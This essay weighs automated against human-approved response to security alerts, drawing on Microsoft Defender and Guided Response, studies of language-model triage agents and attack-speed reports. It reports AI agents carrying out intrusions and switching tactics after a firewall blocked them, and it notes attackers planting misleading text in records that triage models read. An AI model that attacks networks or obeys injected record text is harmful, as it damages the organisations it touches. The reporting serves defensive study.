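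Microsoft's system grades each incident as a true positive, a false positive or a benign positive, a loosely defined category for activity that is informational and not an attack. It describes the incident by the organisation, the detectors that fired, the severity and several dozen other measurements, then compresses this description into about 40 numbers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, assigns the grade. Microsoft retrains the forest every week on the grades its customers' analysts gave to past incidents.

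It also searches the organisation's last 180 days of incidents for up to five similar ones. It first picks those in which exactly the same detectors fired, then fills any remaining places with those whose numerical descriptions are closest. Microsoft's security researchers checked a sample of these recommendations and judged 94% relevant.

For the response, a second random forest recommends containing a user's account, isolating a machine or stopping a virtual machine. The analyst can accept or reject the advice. Freitas and Gharib considered full automation impractical in most cases because it would need about 99% confidence to avoid disabling important systems by mistake.

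Microsoft reports 87% precision and 41% recall for the model's incident grades, but the two figures come from different settings. When the model graded every incident in the test data, precision was 87% and recall 86%, averaged over the three grades and 12 regions. The live product shows a grade only if the model is confident enough to be right about 90% of the time, which is the case for 41% of incidents. For recommended actions, Microsoft reports 99% precision and 62% recall, where 62% is again the share of cases in which the live product makes a recommendation.

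Averages also obscure the most important error, which is missing a real attack. In the one region with a full breakdown, customers' analysts had graded 1,149 incidents as real attacks, and the model graded 220 of them, or 19%, as something else. Those 220 are 2.4% of all 9,160 incidents in the test, which is the figure Freitas and Gharib give when they call this error rare. The model made the opposite error on 128, or 1.6%, of the 8,011 incidents that the analysts had not graded as attacks.

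These figures measure agreement with the analysts, who can be wrong. If a team habitually closes one kind of alert without investigating, the model learns to do the same and its score improves. Four-fifths of the disagreements in that region involved the benign positive grade, which teams define differently.

Guided Response is an older type of system. In 2024, Microsoft used language models in other parts of Copilot for Security, for example to summarise incidents, but not to produce Guided Response's recommendations. In 2025 it added AI agents to the product, including one that triages emails staff have reported as phishing. These agents collect their own evidence, whereas Guided Response could only compare an incident with earlier ones.

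### Language models and agents that investigate

A language model receives an alert as text, along with instructions and perhaps the surrounding records. An AI agent can also search the SIEM, look up addresses and read the device inventory, using each result to decide what to look for next. The model's developer has trained it on an enormous amount of general text, so a security team can use it without labelled alerts of its own. The output is a verdict with written reasons. For the accounts laptop, the reasons might include that no maintenance was scheduled, that no other machine in the company had ever contacted the outside address, and that the account logged in to the file server two minutes later.

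*CORTEX* (2025) divides this work among several agents. One chooses the line of investigation, others collect evidence, and another weighs it. The developers report substantially fewer false positives than with a single agent. Tests like this one are hard to compare because they use different alerts, models and sources of correct answers.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more realistic tests. The researchers replayed four days of records from an existing dataset, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. An agent received one alert at a time and had to find everything else by searching. The correct answers came from the dataset's log of the attack rather than an analyst's opinion. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to the attack. The researchers tried OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in five arrangements, from a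 single pass with up to three searches to versions that reviewed their own conclusions, and compared them with their own system, AIDA.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested newer models on two smaller sets of alerts from public datasets. One set had equal numbers of attacks and false alarms, quite unlike a real alert queue. Canale tested Google's Gemini models on alerts from the simulated company and counted an attack as lost only if the model closed every alert about it. The correct answers for those alerts came from the simulator.

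The table shows the errors in both directions. For Tsegai and colleagues, the counts of harmless alerts are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | System | Real attacks dismissed | Harmless alerts passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues | GPT-4.1, single pass | 91 of 225 (40%) | about 1 of 1,022 (0.1%) |
| Tsegai and colleagues | GPT-4.1, asking itself checking questions | 158 of 225 (70%) | about 69 of 1,022 (7%) |
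| Tsegai and colleagues | GPT-4.1 in AIDA | 7 of 225 (3%) | about 12 of 1,022 (1%) |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, larger set | GPT-5 | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0 of 50 |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, larger set | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, smaller set | GPT-5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 30 |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, smaller set | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 30 (10%) |
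| Canale | Gemini 4 | 12 of 39 (31%) | 3.3 of 32.7 a day (10%) |

Most of these systems filter out false alarms very well, but their results on real attacks range from excellent to worryingly poor. The age of the model explains only part of this range, since the best and worst results in the largest test came from the same model.

#### Why agents dismiss real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues read the agents' search histories to find out what had gone wrong. The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless, though it may mean only that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. One arrangement, which searched step by step, dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches returned nothing, but only 30.3% of those for which at least one search returned a record.

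Asking the model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. In one setup, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In the version with checking questions, it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. The agents also investigated no more thoroughly before closing an alert than before passing it on, even though nobody may look at a closed alert again.

AIDA addresses each of these problems. One agent plans the searches and commits to a verdict. Another looks for contradictions and missing evidence without access to the first one's reasoning. A separate judge then decides or requests another round. It may close an alert only if the investigation is sufficiently complete or there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless. On a smaller sample, the much smaller open model Qwen3.5 9B did almost as well in this setup, which suggests that the procedure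 mattered more than the model.

There are good reasons to expect AIDA to do worse elsewhere. Its designers had studied the errors on these same 1,247 alerts before they tested it on them. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither rule fired on anything harmless in the sample. A filter that forwarded every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. Nobody could have known beforehand that this filter would do so well, and on a busy public web server faulty requests from ordinary visitors would trigger the same rules. Nearly all the attack alerts concerned noisy scans of a website, so the test is weak evidence of how AIDA would handle intrusions like the one on the accounts laptop, where the attacker already has a password.

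#### Better evidence and limits on closing alerts

Canale's results show how much a language model depends on the methods that run before it. In one simulated period, 37% of all attacks were still in the analysts' queue after Gemini 4 reviewed alerts from simple correlation. When the alerts came from the version that followed links between machines and accounts, the figure was 67%, with the same number of false alarms. The better correlation found more attacks and usually raised several alerts about each one, so an attack could stay in the queue even if the model wrongly closed some of its alerts.

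Canale also restricted which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and Gemini 4 cut the false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8 without losing any of the 127. In three new periods, it lost four attacks.

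### Why laboratory scores fall in use

Security software usually performs worse at a customer's site than in the published test. Ndichu and colleagues found that only nine of the 87 main studies in their survey used data from a working security operations center. Only one study, by some of the survey's authors, tested a method in more than one environment.

Much of the trouble comes from the test data. About two-thirds of the surveyed studies on filtering alerts use CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset that supplied the smaller set in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. The dataset contains records of network connections, not alerts, and other researchers have documented faults in it. Public datasets also tend to contain staged attacks against artificial background traffic. If the attack traffic differs from the background in some irrelevant way, such as the machine it comes from, a model can learn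 that difference, much as MalConv learned to recognise compilers.

The way researchers divide the data can also inflate scores. Many choose test records at random from the whole dataset. A model may then be trained on attacks from June and tested on attacks from March, so its training data includes later versions of the malware in the test. In practice, a detector can be trained only on past data. Ndichu and colleagues recommend training on earlier records and testing on later ones.

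Even a fair test goes out of date because networks and attacks change, which engineers call drift. Canale trained a classifier on three months of Windows programs and tested it on the next eleven. It still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly, so a team that watched only that measure would not have noticed a problem. But the threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another, up to six times the expected number of false alarms. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total, and the classifier caught only 70 to 96% of it, compared with 97 to 99% for familiar families. Monthly retraining kept the overall catch rate at 96% or higher.

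Retraining needs new labels from analysts, who may be tired or in a hurry. It can't help with an attack that nobody has recognised yet. Canale wrote ten new types of attack after tuning the simulated company's detection rules. The best correlation system found 97% of the attack types that existed when the rules were tuned, but only 30% of the new ones.

A model can also learn facts that hold only in one organisation. Ndichu and colleagues give the example of a machine that is always harmless in the training data because the security team runs its scanner from it. At another company, the same pattern of connections could come from an intruder looking for a way in. The model would probably also miss an intruder who took over the scanning machine itself.

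Some methods have nevertheless done very well in real SOCs. In a 2021 study cited by the survey, Ban and colleagues caught 99.6% of the most critical alerts at one organisation, with a false positive rate of 0.001%. It is unclear how well their method would work elsewhere, because they studied only that organisation and their features are not public. Even with a low false positive rate, most alerts can still be false, because attacks make up such a small share of events.

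### What language models ease and what remains

Language models reduce the need for local labels. Tsegai and colleagues' agents worked without labelled alerts from the network they investigated. A small company that could never collect the many thousands of graded incidents that Guided Response relies on can still use a language model from the first day. Changes within the company are also less of a problem, since an agent can look up who currently owns a laptop instead of relying on its training data.

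They also partly answer Sommer and Paxson. While an anomaly detector can only report that 17 logins are unusual, an agent can find out which files the account opened, whether the user was in the office and whether the same thing happened at the end of the last quarter. It can also explain its reasons in words an analyst can check. But it still depends on the records. If nobody has written down that the accounts department is closing its books early, the agent has the same difficulty as the baseline, and it may give a more persuasive explanation for a wrong answer.

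Language models do not provide dependable probabilities. Canale trained a small model on labelled alerts, and afterwards it gave a confidence of 0.9 for every verdict, so a team could not use that number to apply a cost-based threshold. The training also brought back older classifiers' weakness on unfamiliar attacks. The model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types absent from its training, compared with 11% of alerts about familiar types. Attackers can also write misleading text into the records that a model reads.

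Test data also remains a problem, perhaps a worse one. Developers may have trained a model on web pages that describe a public dataset and its attacks, in which case a high score partly reflects memorisation. Researchers can reduce this risk with new or private data, but organisations seldom release real alerts.

Finally, an agent that triages alerts can examine only what other detectors have flagged. Canale's complete system, with Gemini 4 as the last stage, found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types its rules had been tuned on. It found 14 of 81 attacks (17%) of the types Canale wrote later.

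## The view that software should contain attacks without waiting

Some people want software to contain attacks without waiting for approval, because an attacker who controls a laptop keeps working while an analyst reads the alert. They argue that damage grows every minute, that getting approval takes longer than the attack, and that isolating a healthy laptop for an hour does far less harm than letting an infection spread.

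According to Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, security teams designed their procedures for human opponents and so assume they have time to "validate, escalate and decide". That delay becomes a weakness when an attacker's software can find a flaw, exploit it and move to the next machine unaided.

In 2018 the security company CrowdStrike introduced "breakout time", the time an intruder needs to get from the first machine to another, as a benchmark for how fast defenders must react. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*, reports that chief executive George Kurtz declared in September 2026 that "breakout time is over". The company's president, Michael Sentonas, said, "There's no gap left to measure." Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) recommends that security teams use AI to contain threats "at machine speed".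 CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft all sell software that contains attacks, and most of the figures on attack speed come from them and their competitors.

The cost-based threshold for investigating alerts can be adapted to show how much the argument depends on speed. The cost of a missed attack becomes W, the extra damage an attacker would do while the software waits for approval, and the cost of a wasted investigation becomes C, the cost of isolating the laptop for nothing. If the person would eventually make the right decision, acting at once is cheaper than waiting when the probability of an attack, p, is high enough:

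p > C / (C + W)

Suppose that a wrongful isolation costs $200 in lost work, that an infection that spreads would cost $100,000, and that waiting an hour gives it a 10% chance of spreading (these numbers are invented). W is then $10,000, and isolating the laptop at once pays off as long as p is above about 2%, so the software could be wrong 49 times out of 50 and still save money. But if the chance of spreading in that hour is only 0.1%, W falls to $100 and p has to exceed 67%.

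Supporters of this view accept limits on automation. Computer Weekly's article sets four conditions. The software needs information about what a machine is for and what depends on it. Its actions should start within tight limits, which widen only as confidence in it grows. Staff must be able to reverse its actions quickly and to understand why it took them. The article also warns that without a clear picture of the network, automated defence risks becoming "automated guesswork".

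### How Microsoft's attack disruption works

Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender products, already contains some attacks without human approval. Microsoft claims that it has 99% precision, the level that Guided Response's developers thought full automation would need. At that precision, about one containment in a hundred would hit something harmless.

Defender first joins signals into incidents, as it does for Guided Response, but it moves on to containment only if an incident is very probably an attack. One suspicious file or address isn't enough. Defender uses several kinds of model for this, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and small language models.

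Defender then works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls. Microsoft described an August 2023 attack on a medical research lab. The attackers reset the password of the lab's main administrator account at about 4 a.m. on a Friday. Minutes later they used the account to scan the network, and they opened a remote session on a database server and tried to tamper with its security software. Signals from that server and the account's unusual behaviour led Defender to classify the account as compromised.

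Next, Defender chooses an action. It has four main ones:

- isolate a device, which cuts it off from nearly everything except the security services that analysts need to investigate it;
- contain a device, which makes the protected computers refuse its traffic, and which can also work against a machine that does not run Defender;
- disable an account in the organisation's directory, such as Active Directory;
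- contain an account, which leaves it active in the directory but makes the protected computers refuse it.

Disabling an account blocks it centrally, so an attacker who has taken over the directory servers could override the block. When an account is contained instead, each protected computer enforces the block itself. It can refuse new logins, deny access to shared files and end open sessions.

Defender carries out the chosen action and marks the incident so that analysts can see what it did, which puts them on the loop. Finally, the machine or account has to be released. Analysts can undo every automatic action, and isolation also has a time limit.

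Microsoft first tests new detectors in audit mode, where they take no action, and then releases them gradually. Customers can exempt particular accounts, devices and addresses from automatic containment, though Microsoft advises against this.

Isolation is more limited than the other actions. Microsoft's documentation still labels it a preview, and it works only on workstations that run Defender's endpoint software, so it could cut off the accounts laptop but not the file server. The time limit protects a company from losing a healthy laptop for days. But if nobody removes the attacker's program before the limit expires, for example over a long weekend, the laptop could go back on the network with the program still on it.

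Containment also leaves work for people. At the research lab, Defender blocked the administrator account from reaching shared files across the network. People then had to end the attackers' sessions on two servers and disable the account.

Microsoft's other example from 2023 is better evidence for acting without approval. Attackers using Akira ransomware, which encrypts files for ransom, entered an engineering company's network on a Sunday evening. About half an hour after their activity began, they tried to encrypt devices remotely with a stolen account. Defender had already identified the account as compromised, so the protected devices blocked it. The attackers tried other accounts later that day and also failed. An analyst could have blocked the first account within half an hour, but many companies have nobody monitoring their networks on a Sunday evening.

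### The 128 seconds at QNET

Microsoft introduced automatic device isolation in 2026 with an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. The post gives this timeline:

| Time | What happened | Seconds since first detection |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30–09:22 | A user opened a malicious file. It started mshta.exe, a genuine Windows tool, which fetched a second program from the attacker's server. | |
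| 09:23:20 | The second program ran, and two detection engines raised alerts within the same second. | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | Defender chose to isolate the computer. | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | Defender started the isolation. | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | The computer was offline. | 128 |

The 128 seconds begin at the first alert, not at the start of the attack. According to this timeline, the user had opened the file between 80 seconds and 53 minutes before the alert, so isolation came between about three and a half and 55 minutes after the attacker first got a program running. But another table in the same post puts the opening of the file at about 09:23:20, the moment of detection. The post doesn't make clear which is correct, so the attacker may have had two minutes on the computer or most of an hour.

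The attacker's program also ran during the 128 seconds. Microsoft saw signs that it was setting itself up to run again after a restart, but no attempt to reach other machines before or after the isolation. The company argues that waiting for a person could have given the attacker time to steal passwords and secure long-term access. That is plausible, but a single incident can't show what the attacker would have done next.

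Defender took 102 of the 128 seconds to reach its decision. If an analyst had been watching at 09:25:02 and had taken one minute to approve the isolation, the isolation would have finished after 188 seconds. The software is only slightly faster than an attentive analyst with all the evidence ready, but it could be hours faster than one who is asleep, in a meeting or busy with another alert.

QNET uses the feature for that reason. It relies on the software for the first five minutes of a serious incident. Ben Bredenkamp, chief information officer of QI Group, says his team can now concentrate on finding the cause because the threat is already under control.

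### How fast attackers move

The best-known measure of attack speed is breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals' breakout time averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest was 27 seconds. Columbus gives earlier averages of 1 hour 58 minutes from the 2018 report and 48 minutes from the 2025 report.

Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA y pueden requerir solo 27 segundos* (2026) points out that the average covers only incidents in which CrowdStrike saw the intruder move to another machine. CrowdStrike did not attribute the 27-second case to AI, and Kurtz later called it "human speed with better tools". Breakout can also happen before any damage, since an intruder who has reached a second machine may still need to find the payroll files and copy them.

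Palo Alto Networks measured the time to data theft in more than 750 major incidents. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) explains that the fastest quarter of intrusions took 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of entry.

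Attackers can use stolen passwords even sooner than stolen files. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) describes 27 cases in which malicious software collected saved passwords and other login data. The security company Elastic found that attackers logged in with this data an average of eight minutes after infection.

#### AI agents in 2026

Most of these figures describe attacks from 2025 or earlier, when security companies saw little evidence of attacks run by AI. *Nowhere, man* (2026), by the security company Sophos, covers 661 cases up to October 2025, and the company's responders verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a fake video that led to no intrusion. The evidence has since grown quickly. CrowdStrike's October 2026 report, as Columbus describes it, counts three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of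 2026 as in the first, even though the second half had not ended. Coker (2026) reports in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* that Microsoft found AI has cut the time attackers need to find passwords, move between machines and copy data from days to minutes.

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, while people issue dozens. In July 2026 an agent completed an entire attack on one of Amazon's honeypots in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. It sometimes responded in under half a second, faster than a person could have read the output. But the honeypot may have been easier to attack than a defended network.

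An attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation better shows what agents do when they are blocked. After a firewall or access control stopped its first attempt, the agent switched tactics within 29 seconds and targeted the domain controller, an Active Directory server. It took another 17 minutes to extract five password hashes, the scrambled form in which such servers store passwords. No person could have responded to each command, but 17 minutes would have been enough for an analyst on duty to cut off the machine the agent was using. CrowdStrike could study this campaign only because the attackers had left their tools in open directories, and more careful attackers may work differently.

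#### What 22 seconds and 14 days measure

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), published by Google's incident response business, Mandiant, gives a median of 22 seconds for the hand-off between criminal groups and a median of 14 days before anyone discovered an intrusion. The two figures seem to support opposite conclusions.

The hand-off happens when one group breaks into a network and passes its access to another, which then steals data or deploys ransomware. The median time between break-in and hand-off was more than eight hours in 2022. It has since fallen to 22 seconds because the first group now often installs the second group's preferred software, or a hidden connection for it, during the original break-in. The 22 seconds is therefore only the time until the second group has access, and any damage could come hours or days later.

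The change still strengthens the case for speed. A team that found ordinary malware on a laptop in 2022 could often deal with it the same afternoon, before anyone more dangerous arrived. Kutscher now advises teams to treat such routine alerts as urgent. Automatic containment may not help much here, because routine alerts are often weak evidence and Defender acts only on incidents it rates as near-certain. In the accounts example, Defender might not rate the tool and the outside address that highly until the login to the file server, when the attacker would already have moved.

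The 14-day figure can mislead people in the other direction. It measures how long intruders went unnoticed, but the wait for approval starts only when a person or a system detects them. An intruder might explore quietly for 13 days and start encrypting files on the fourteenth. If the encryption triggers the first alert, the defenders have minutes to respond, however long the intruder has been there.

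The median for espionage was 122 days, and Kutscher gives the same figure for North Korean IT workers who take jobs under false identities. Some spies work from routers and other network equipment that can't run EDR. Kutscher reports that BRICKSTORM, a program used this way, has stayed undetected for nearly 400 days. Automatic containment can't act on an undetected intruder, so these victims mainly need better records of activity on that equipment.

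Sophos found a much shorter median stay of three days. Most of its cases came from customers whose systems it already monitored, and 84% involved organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, so its sample probably differs a lot from Mandiant's. Intruders typically tried to reach the directory servers after 3.4 hours but didn't copy data out until about 79 hours. Detection came about two hours after the copying. In those cases, the alert came too late for even an instant response to stop the data from leaving.

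Sophos also found that criminals deployed 88% of ransomware outside business hours in the victim's time zone. This seems to be the best argument for automatic containment, and it doesn't depend on AI or on record-breaking attacks. A company with analysts on duty only from nine to five would have had nobody available to approve containment in most of these cases.

### A time budget for the laptop

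These figures can be used to estimate how much delay approval would add in the accounts department. Suppose EDR raises a convincing alert two minutes after the attacker's program starts on the laptop. If Defender then takes 128 seconds, as it did at QNET, the laptop is offline about four minutes after the program starts.

When people must approve containment, the result depends on the team. Ontinue's *The Seven-Minute Ransomware Containment* describes a case in which the company's AI assembled the evidence before its analysts looked at the alert. The analysts isolated a server seven minutes after the alert, before encryption began. Ontinue chose this case to advertise its service, so it shows what is possible more than what is usual.

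Cyberbit, which runs simulated attacks for security teams, reports a median of 71 minutes between detection and the first response across more than 1,600 exercises (Cyberbit, 2026). Real delays may be longer, because teams in an exercise expect an attack. But some teams might isolate a laptop faster than they respond to a whole simulated attack.

The table compares these delays with four points in an attack. It counts the first response in Cyberbit's exercises as the moment the laptop was contained. In the last row, the alert comes at 11 p.m. and an analyst first sees it at 8 a.m.

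| Who isolates the laptop | Time from start of attack | Before the attacker uses a stolen password (8 minutes)? | Before the attacker reaches another machine (29 minutes)? | Before data theft in a fast attack (72 minutes)? | Before data theft in a typical Sophos case (79 hours)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 4 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst with the evidence ready | 9 minutes | No, by a minute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
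| Team at Cyberbit's median speed | 73 minutes | No | No | No, by a minute | Yes |
| Analyst who arrives in the morning | 9 hours | No | No | No | Yes |

Differences of one minute are meaningless because the figures come from different sets of incidents and real attacks vary widely around them. The large gaps are more reliable. A prepared analyst is nearly as good as the software against most of these attacks, but a fast attacker has enough time to finish if the alert waits in an ordinary queue or nobody is in the office.

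The time available also depends on an early alert. Teams in Cyberbit's exercises took a median of 62 minutes to detect an attack. If the alert about the laptop came that late, software would isolate the laptop after 64 minutes, half an hour after the average intruder had moved on from it. The software might still stop a fast theft, but a team that needed another 71 minutes would be too late.

Isolating the laptop also doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen password. If they copied it in the first minute, they could log in from another computer to anything the account can reach from outside, such as email. Microsoft therefore recommends containing both the device and the account. The time budget applies to both, but blocking the account does more harm if the user turns out to be innocent.

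### Where the wait decides the outcome

Waiting does the most harm with ransomware and quick data theft that trigger a convincing alert before the damage is done, especially at night or on a weekend. These attacks are common. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) attributes at least 52% of attacks with a known motive to extortion or ransomware, and only 4% to espionage alone. Not all extortion and ransomware attacks are fast, but an analyst who sees an alert at 11 p.m. can't tell whether this one is. If the only harm from isolating a laptop is some lost work, it makes sense for software to do it at once.

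Attacks by AI agents will probably add to this group, because an agent can work without breaks or pausing to think about each command. In September 2026 attackers used two previously unknown flaws to break into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit run by volunteers, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. Columbus reports that the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to begin its response and needed another nine to contain the attack. Its volunteers had to meet in person before they could respond. Software with permission to cut off the ticketing system could have saved most of a day, though Defender's isolation feature would not have applied if the system ran on a server.

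Approving containment an hour sooner matters much less when a spy has been inside the network for four months, and it can't recover data that an intruder has already copied. Earlier detection would help far more in such attacks.

Some attacks are too fast even for automatic containment. An intruder who reaches a second machine in 27 seconds would have done so 101 seconds before Defender finished isolating the computer at QNET. Only restrictions already in place can stop an intruder that quickly, such as blocking connections between laptops or limiting each account to the files its user needs. Palo Alto Networks found that faulty settings or gaps in security coverage materially helped attackers in over 90% of the incidents it investigated.

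## The view that a person should carry out every response

Some people think software may analyse and recommend, but a person should perform every action that changes a system. They think an analyst uses the wait for approval to make a better decision, while supporters of automatic containment treat it as lost time. In the *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) from CSIRO, an Australian research agency, CSIRO scientist Mohan Baruwal Chhetri describes a trial that kept people in charge in this way. A language model helped analysts with alerts, reports and code "while leaving judgement calls to the human expert".

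In the accounts department, an AI agent with read-only access would gather the records of the tool, the outside address and the login, and recommend isolating the laptop and disabling the account. An analyst would then check the records and phone the user rather than send an email, which an intruder on the laptop could read and answer. If the user had never seen the tool, the analyst would use the EDR console to isolate the laptop. If the user said a consultant was installing new payroll software, she would confirm this with the consultant's firm and close the alert.

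Deciding what to do about the account is harder. Suppose the user is the only person who can release this month's salaries, and the bank's deadline is in two hours. The analyst could reset the password, move the user to a clean computer and watch the account until the payments have gone out. An agent could recommend this only if somebody had told it about the deadline.

### Context and accountability

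*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a study at a large university, gives some idea of how much local knowledge matters. It describes an AI agent called the Companion, which the researchers built while two of them worked as analysts in the university's security operations center (SOC). Over about three months, six other analysts used it on 108 tickets, the SOC's records of individual alerts. The Companion could search records and draft a report but could not change any system, so a bad run wasted an investigation but did no other damage.

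The AI system labeled 40 of the alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same detection rule, which looks for tunnels (connections that make a private computer reachable from the internet). Each alert looked odd by itself, but the analysts knew that students run their own devices on this network and that it's not unusual for them to set up tunnels.

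A team can write such facts down, though. The Companion's users could edit its instructions, and a line about student tunnels might have settled most of those 15 alerts. Software can also message a user to ask whether he started a program. The argument from context is therefore strongest for things nobody thought to record, such as the salary deadline.

Accountability remains a problem even with better records. Banstola and colleagues point out that an analyst has to close the ticket and take responsibility for the decision, even if the AI gave her wrong information. If she cuts off the payroll system by mistake, her manager can ask her why, retrain her or dismiss her, and knowing this gives her a reason to be careful that software doesn't have. Some laws also require human oversight of certain AI systems.

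But a person can be accountable for automated responses without approving each one. A manager who lets software isolate every laptop with known malware can answer for that rule, just as somebody answers for the settings of an ordinary firewall. And an analyst who approves a recommendation every minute or two is answering for decisions she hardly made. The organisation knows whom to blame, but its decisions are no better. Holding her accountable improves them only if she has enough time and evidence to check a recommendation, and permission to refuse it.

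### How analysts divide the work

The trial that CSIRO described took place at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems. Singh, Tariq and colleagues analysed 3,090 queries that 45 of its analysts sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 over the ten months from May 2023 to March 2024 (*LLMs in the SOC*, 2025). CSIRO and eSentire funded the research.

Analysts asked most often about commands (31% of queries), typically what a particular command does. Another 22% of queries were requests to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11% concerned code. Only about 4% of all queries were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, 3% were requests for a verdict, and these came from just seven analysts.

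Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. The set-up suggests another explanation. Analysts had little reason to ask GPT-4 for a verdict, because it had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems and eSentire did not let them give it confidential data. One analyst made about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 used the model only lightly. The researchers did not measure whether the model made anyone faster or more accurate.

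The Companion could look up information, and it gave a verdict on every ticket whether or not the analysts wanted one. Their reactions support Singh and colleagues' interpretation. The analysts used at least part of the Companion's text in 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%. The 69% overstates the recommendations' popularity, because the Companion recommended no action for alerts it considered harmless. The analysts removed the recommended action from 34 of the 70 tickets that the Companion called uncertain or malicious, and they never added an action of their own.

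Nobody independently checked whether the analysts were right, so they may have spared 34 people a pointless interruption or left an intruder alone. They also chose which tickets to give the Companion, and the SOC's managers let only experienced analysts use it.

Interviews suggest that many practitioners would set similar limits on AI. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, spoke to 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They worried most that people would rely too much on the models and miss attacks. They were still keen to adopt the technology because they felt competition left them little choice. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption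 in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) likewise cites earlier studies in which practitioners saw AI as an aid and did not want it to work autonomously. Practitioners know the work well, but they also have an interest in keeping their jobs.

### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Human approval protects an organisation only if the person notices when the software is wrong. That becomes less likely with alert fatigue, the loss of attention and accuracy that sets in when analysts face too many alerts, most of them false. Ndichu and colleagues propose three ways to measure it: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the false positive rate, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. A team has alert fatigue when at least one of these exceeds what the team can tolerate. Overloaded analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts or skimming the queue for those a tool rates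 as severe, so an attacker who triggers only minor alerts may escape notice.

*Cry Wolf* (2020) cites research showing that people who monitor alarms perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common. The habit of dismissing alerts is hard to break because it's partly reasonable, since an analyst who has closed forty identical alerts as harmless would probably be right to close the next one too.

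Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it. It can lead an analyst to act on a false warning, or to do nothing because the software found nothing wrong. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject correct advice. In an experiment outside computer security, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning.

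### An experiment with wrong advice

Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on wrong advice in a working SOC. Banstola and colleagues thought controlled experiments weren't feasible at the university because they wanted to disrupt the analysts' work as little as possible. The nearest evidence comes from Microsoft, which tested its own agent for suspicious emails with professional analysts on a survey website.

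Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly divided 167 analysts into three groups. Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Fifty-two worked without AI. Another 56 saw an AI agent's verdicts, could read its reasons, and had the emails it classified as malicious at the top of the queue. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order but saw no verdicts. Microsoft paid the analysts according to speed and accuracy, and catching a malicious email earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless one.

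The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and attached plausible reasons. Each queue contained one malicious email labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious. The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email.

| The email | The agent's verdict | Errors by analysts who saw the verdict | Errors by analysts without AI |
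|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (right) | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless (right) | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the first and third rows could easily be due to chance. The last row is the worrying one, because a wrong "not malicious" verdict from the agent made analysts much more likely to miss a malicious email. They had some reason to trust the agent, since Bono had told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.

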